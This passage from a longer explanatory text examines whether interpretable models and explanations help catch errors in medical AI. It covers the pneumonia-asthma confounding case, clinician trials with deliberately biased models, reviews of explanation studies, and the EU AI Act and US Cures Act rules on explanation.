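A large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers decided not to use the networks on patients.

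They changed their minds because of a less accurate model made of readable rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

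Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they stay at home and 5% die in intensive care, and that 90% of them get intensive care. Their overall death rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. If 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, asthma seems to protect people. A hospital that sent patients with asthma home for this reason would raise their death rate from 6.5% to 20%.

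People often call this confounding by treatment, because the data mix the effect of asthma with the effect of intensive care. Intensive care is strictly a step between asthma and survival rather than a confounder, since it doesn't influence whether someone has asthma, but it misleads a model in the same way. The death rate the model learns for asthma is an average over patients with and without intensive care, so it depends on who gets that care. If a hospital then uses the model to decide who gets it, this changes the average and makes the model's predictions wrong.

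A good test score would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care, so the rule improved the predictions for them too. A test at another hospital would not have exposed it either if that hospital treated asthma in the same way.

The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the rule because a simpler model had found it in the same data. This is plausible, but they never showed it. They knew how to correct a network for asthma, such as by removing that input, but they rejected the networks because similar patterns might remain undiscovered. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually intensive treatment, a network could have learned to recommend sending them home.

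### Models that people can read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a newer kind of readable model:

g(E[Y | X]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

As in SGShift, g converts a probability to log-odds. Each fⱼ is a curve, such as risk against age, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid for a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. The prediction is the sum of these terms, so plots of them show the model exactly.

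The readable model reached an AUROC of 0.857 on new patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so they were probably only slightly better than the readable model.

The plots showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the earlier project had missed. The researchers suspect that these patients also get earlier or more intensive care. The heart rate plot revealed a fault in the records. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

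Doctors can repair such a model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it may not be enough, because in the invented example a patient with asthma would then get about the same 10% risk as other patients, which is half the true risk at home. The right value has to come from medical knowledge, because too few patients with asthma stayed at home to estimate it precisely from the data. If the developer instead removes asthma from the data and retrains the model, the pattern may return through a proxy such as wheezing, which was also among the 46 inputs.

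Whether the model needs repair depends on how it is used. Caruana (2022) considers the original model good for health insurers, who want to know the risk under the usual care, but not for deciding on treatment.

People can read a model and still miss a confounder. The asthma term attracted attention because it had the wrong sign, but a term that raises the predicted risk for patients with portable scans would seem medically reasonable, so readers could overlook it. Large models are also harder to inspect. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, and discussed only the six most important for each of three patients.

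### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Researchers found the asthma rule in a project where they had time to discuss it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations also protect clinicians judging individual cases. Regulators had recommended explanations as a safeguard against a model's errors.

Their randomised study, published in JAMA in 2023, involved 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without a model, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. The table shows the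 change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study is therefore good evidence that these explanations don't cancel the harm from a biased model, but they could make the harm slightly worse or remove more than half of it.

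*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall while arguing that explanations can be counterproductive. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because accuracy fell further without explanations.

Jabbour told Medical Xpress (2023) that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Heat maps make this difficult. For example, if a model overestimates pneumonia risk in old people, its heat map might highlight signs of age in the lungs and reassure the doctor.

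The same group later tested a different safeguard, hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave similar cases to 259 clinicians, without explanations. Some clinicians saw every prediction. Others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The table covers only the diagnoses for which the system would withhold its prediction.

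| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Missed treatments among patients who needed them | Unnecessary treatments among patients who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient did not have the disease. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, an advantage a real system would not have. It would have to guess which predictions are wrong, which is hardest after an unnoticed shift.

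Wrong advice can have a much larger effect than in these two studies. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which built trust, much as a model's accuracy in a hospital does before a shift.

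### Results from other experiments

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 health professionals each. Of the thirteen that tested whether explanations improve performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. This count gives small studies the same weight as large ones. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

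*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more favourable results. In the study, 76 dermatologists were asked to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 pictures. The AI's explanations marked regions of the skin and described them in terms dermatologists use. Accuracy, averaged over the two diagnoses, was 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

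The gain is roughly half a picture per dermatologist. The dermatologists judged the pictures without explanations before seeing them with explanations, so some of the gain may come from seeing the pictures twice. A fairer design would show half of the dermatologists the explanations first.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. Only eight of the studies in the review (15.7%) received a low risk-of-bias rating.

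Some of the disagreement may be due to differences in the type of explanation and the user's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites one study in which radiologists did better with explanations of the features in a particular image than with comparisons to typical examples. It cites another in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly. The second finding gives some reason to doubt that explanations will expose confounders, because experts are more likely to recognise that a cue is misleading.

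Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that 88% thought it important for a model to explain its diagnosis. Half of the participants also trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations, though the survey can't show whether they would have trusted those diagnoses less without the explanations.

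### Better judgment or more persuasion?

An explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone spot an error. Suppose a doctor has to answer yes or no and accepts the model's prediction with probability a, whether or not it is right. If the model is right with probability p, the doctor is right with probability

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a).

Suppose an explanation only makes the model more convincing, so that a rises from 80% to 90%. In the scanner example, the model is right for 78% of patients at the original hospital. The doctor's accuracy there rises from 66.8% to 72.4%, and researchers running a trial would conclude that explanations work. After changes A and B together, the model is right for only 23.6% of patients, and the same explanation lowers the doctor's accuracy from 34.2% to 28.9%.

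A trial has to report separately how often people accept correct and incorrect predictions. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the model was wrong, because they persuaded people to accept its advice. But *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which heat maps raised accuracy on chest X-rays by 4.7 points. People who saw the maps followed the model more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* also reports cases in which an explanation of a wrong prediction led people who had been wrong on their own to the right answer.

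In the Michigan study, accuracy was slightly higher with explanations for both the standard and the biased model. This isn't what we would expect if explanations only persuaded people to follow the model, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule that out. Adebayo's dog-breed study suggests that a warning about possible shortcuts can matter as much as the explanation.

Pooled results are also mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that explanations made no significant difference on average. The same researchers' *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 more recent papers. Across them, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, and the improvement was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

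The two results don't contradict each other. The newer analysis covers only generative AI, not simple prediction models, so many of its explanations are probably written arguments rather than heat maps or scores. It also compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as the task. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. In experiments that also measured the AI alone, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. So an explanation can help people do better than they would alone but still leave them less accurate than the model.

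That comparison depends on the environment. If a shift makes the model less accurate than the doctors, they would do better to ignore its predictions, and a useful explanation would help them realise this. The experiments in these reviews mostly tested whether people can spot individual wrong predictions, which is easier.

Judging people and AI by accuracy alone can encourage unfair decisions, according to *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026). In its experiment on parole decisions, explanations about fairness made the decisions fairer.

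### Should explanation be a condition of use?

After their experiments with COVID-19 detectors, DeGrave and colleagues argued that explanations should be a condition of clinical use. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) called it a false hope that current explanations can make medical AI trustworthy, and preferred to rely on thorough tests of how well a model performs.

Hatherley and colleagues set out the critics' case against explanations. A method that explains a finished model only approximates it, because an explanation that matched the model exactly would be the model. Even a correct account of how a model reached its output does not show that the output is true. People may also trust a model more after reading an explanation with no content, and in one study they cite, empty explanations produced about as much trust as genuine ones.

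One defense of approximate explanations is that doctors also rely on human experts, whose stated reasons often differ from how they reached a judgment. In one experiment, approximate explanations still helped people predict how a model would respond to a change in its inputs. That would be useful after a shift. A doctor who knows that the model gives higher risk estimates for portable scans can correct those estimates when the hospital changes its scanner policy. But the explanation has to identify the portable scan as a reason for the estimate, and heat maps often highlight whatever stands out in an image.

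The COVID-19 detectors give the critics a better argument. A test on outside data revealed the failure, and researchers used explanations afterwards to help find the cause. A hospital with only the test result would have known not to use the detectors.

Defenders of explanations can point to the asthma rule. Testing the model at other hospitals would miss the rule if those hospitals treated asthma the same way. Only a trial in which the model influenced treatment could have exposed it, and patients might have died. Critics might reply that researchers can stop a trial early, and that they can't count on every confounded model containing a rule this strange. Kelly and colleagues call randomised trials the gold standard of evidence but note that they are not always feasible. They recommend that each hospital compare models on a representative set of its own patients, and that developers keep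 measuring performance after a model enters use.

Part of the disagreement is about who reads the explanation. DeGrave and colleagues examined many images, edited some of them and had time to follow up their suspicions, whereas a doctor sees one heat map for one patient. The experiments on clinicians give little support to requiring a heat map with every prediction. They don't count against requiring developers to audit a model before its release, since they didn't test that. An audit can reveal a shortcut that a local test would miss because it still works at the new hospital. Local tests are still useful because they can detect a drop in performance even when nobody can see its cause.

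Audits need better standards too. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Three-quarters found them at least moderately helpful, but 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Of 617 machine-learning papers on explanations, only 11% included a study with users, according to a language model's classification. A legal duty to explain would have little force without an agreed standard for what makes an explanation good enough.

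### What the law requires

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

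The original date of application was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

It is less clear whether the right to an explanation has also been postponed. In *Digital Omnibus AI*, another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that the Act's general application date still stands and that the amendment postpones only some obligations and categories of system. Article 86 belongs to the chapter on monitoring and remedies, so it arguably already applies. But it covers only Annex III systems, and if the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, the right may have little effect before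 then.

Annex III covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. An X-ray detector would usually count as a regulated product instead, so a patient could not use Article 86 to ask why it raised an alarm.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from the rules for medical devices, provided that clinicians can review the basis of each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, but a pneumonia model that listed its reasons might. A clinician who read "low risk because of asthma" could then object. But exempt software also avoids the checks that apply to devices, so a hospital might have to discover a later loss of accuracy by itself.

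Neither law's explanation requirement is likely to reveal a shift. In the scanner example, a patient with a portable scan would get the same explanation before and after change B, because the model is the same. The change affects how often the prediction is right, which shows up only across many patients. The AI Act also contains rules on monitoring a product after its release, and these are better suited to finding a shift.

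A right to an explanation that depends on a complaint also misses errors that look like good news. An applicant who is denied a loan has a reason to ask for an explanation, but a patient with asthma and pneumonia whom a model wrongly rates as low risk goes home relieved and has no reason to ask until the pneumonia gets worse.
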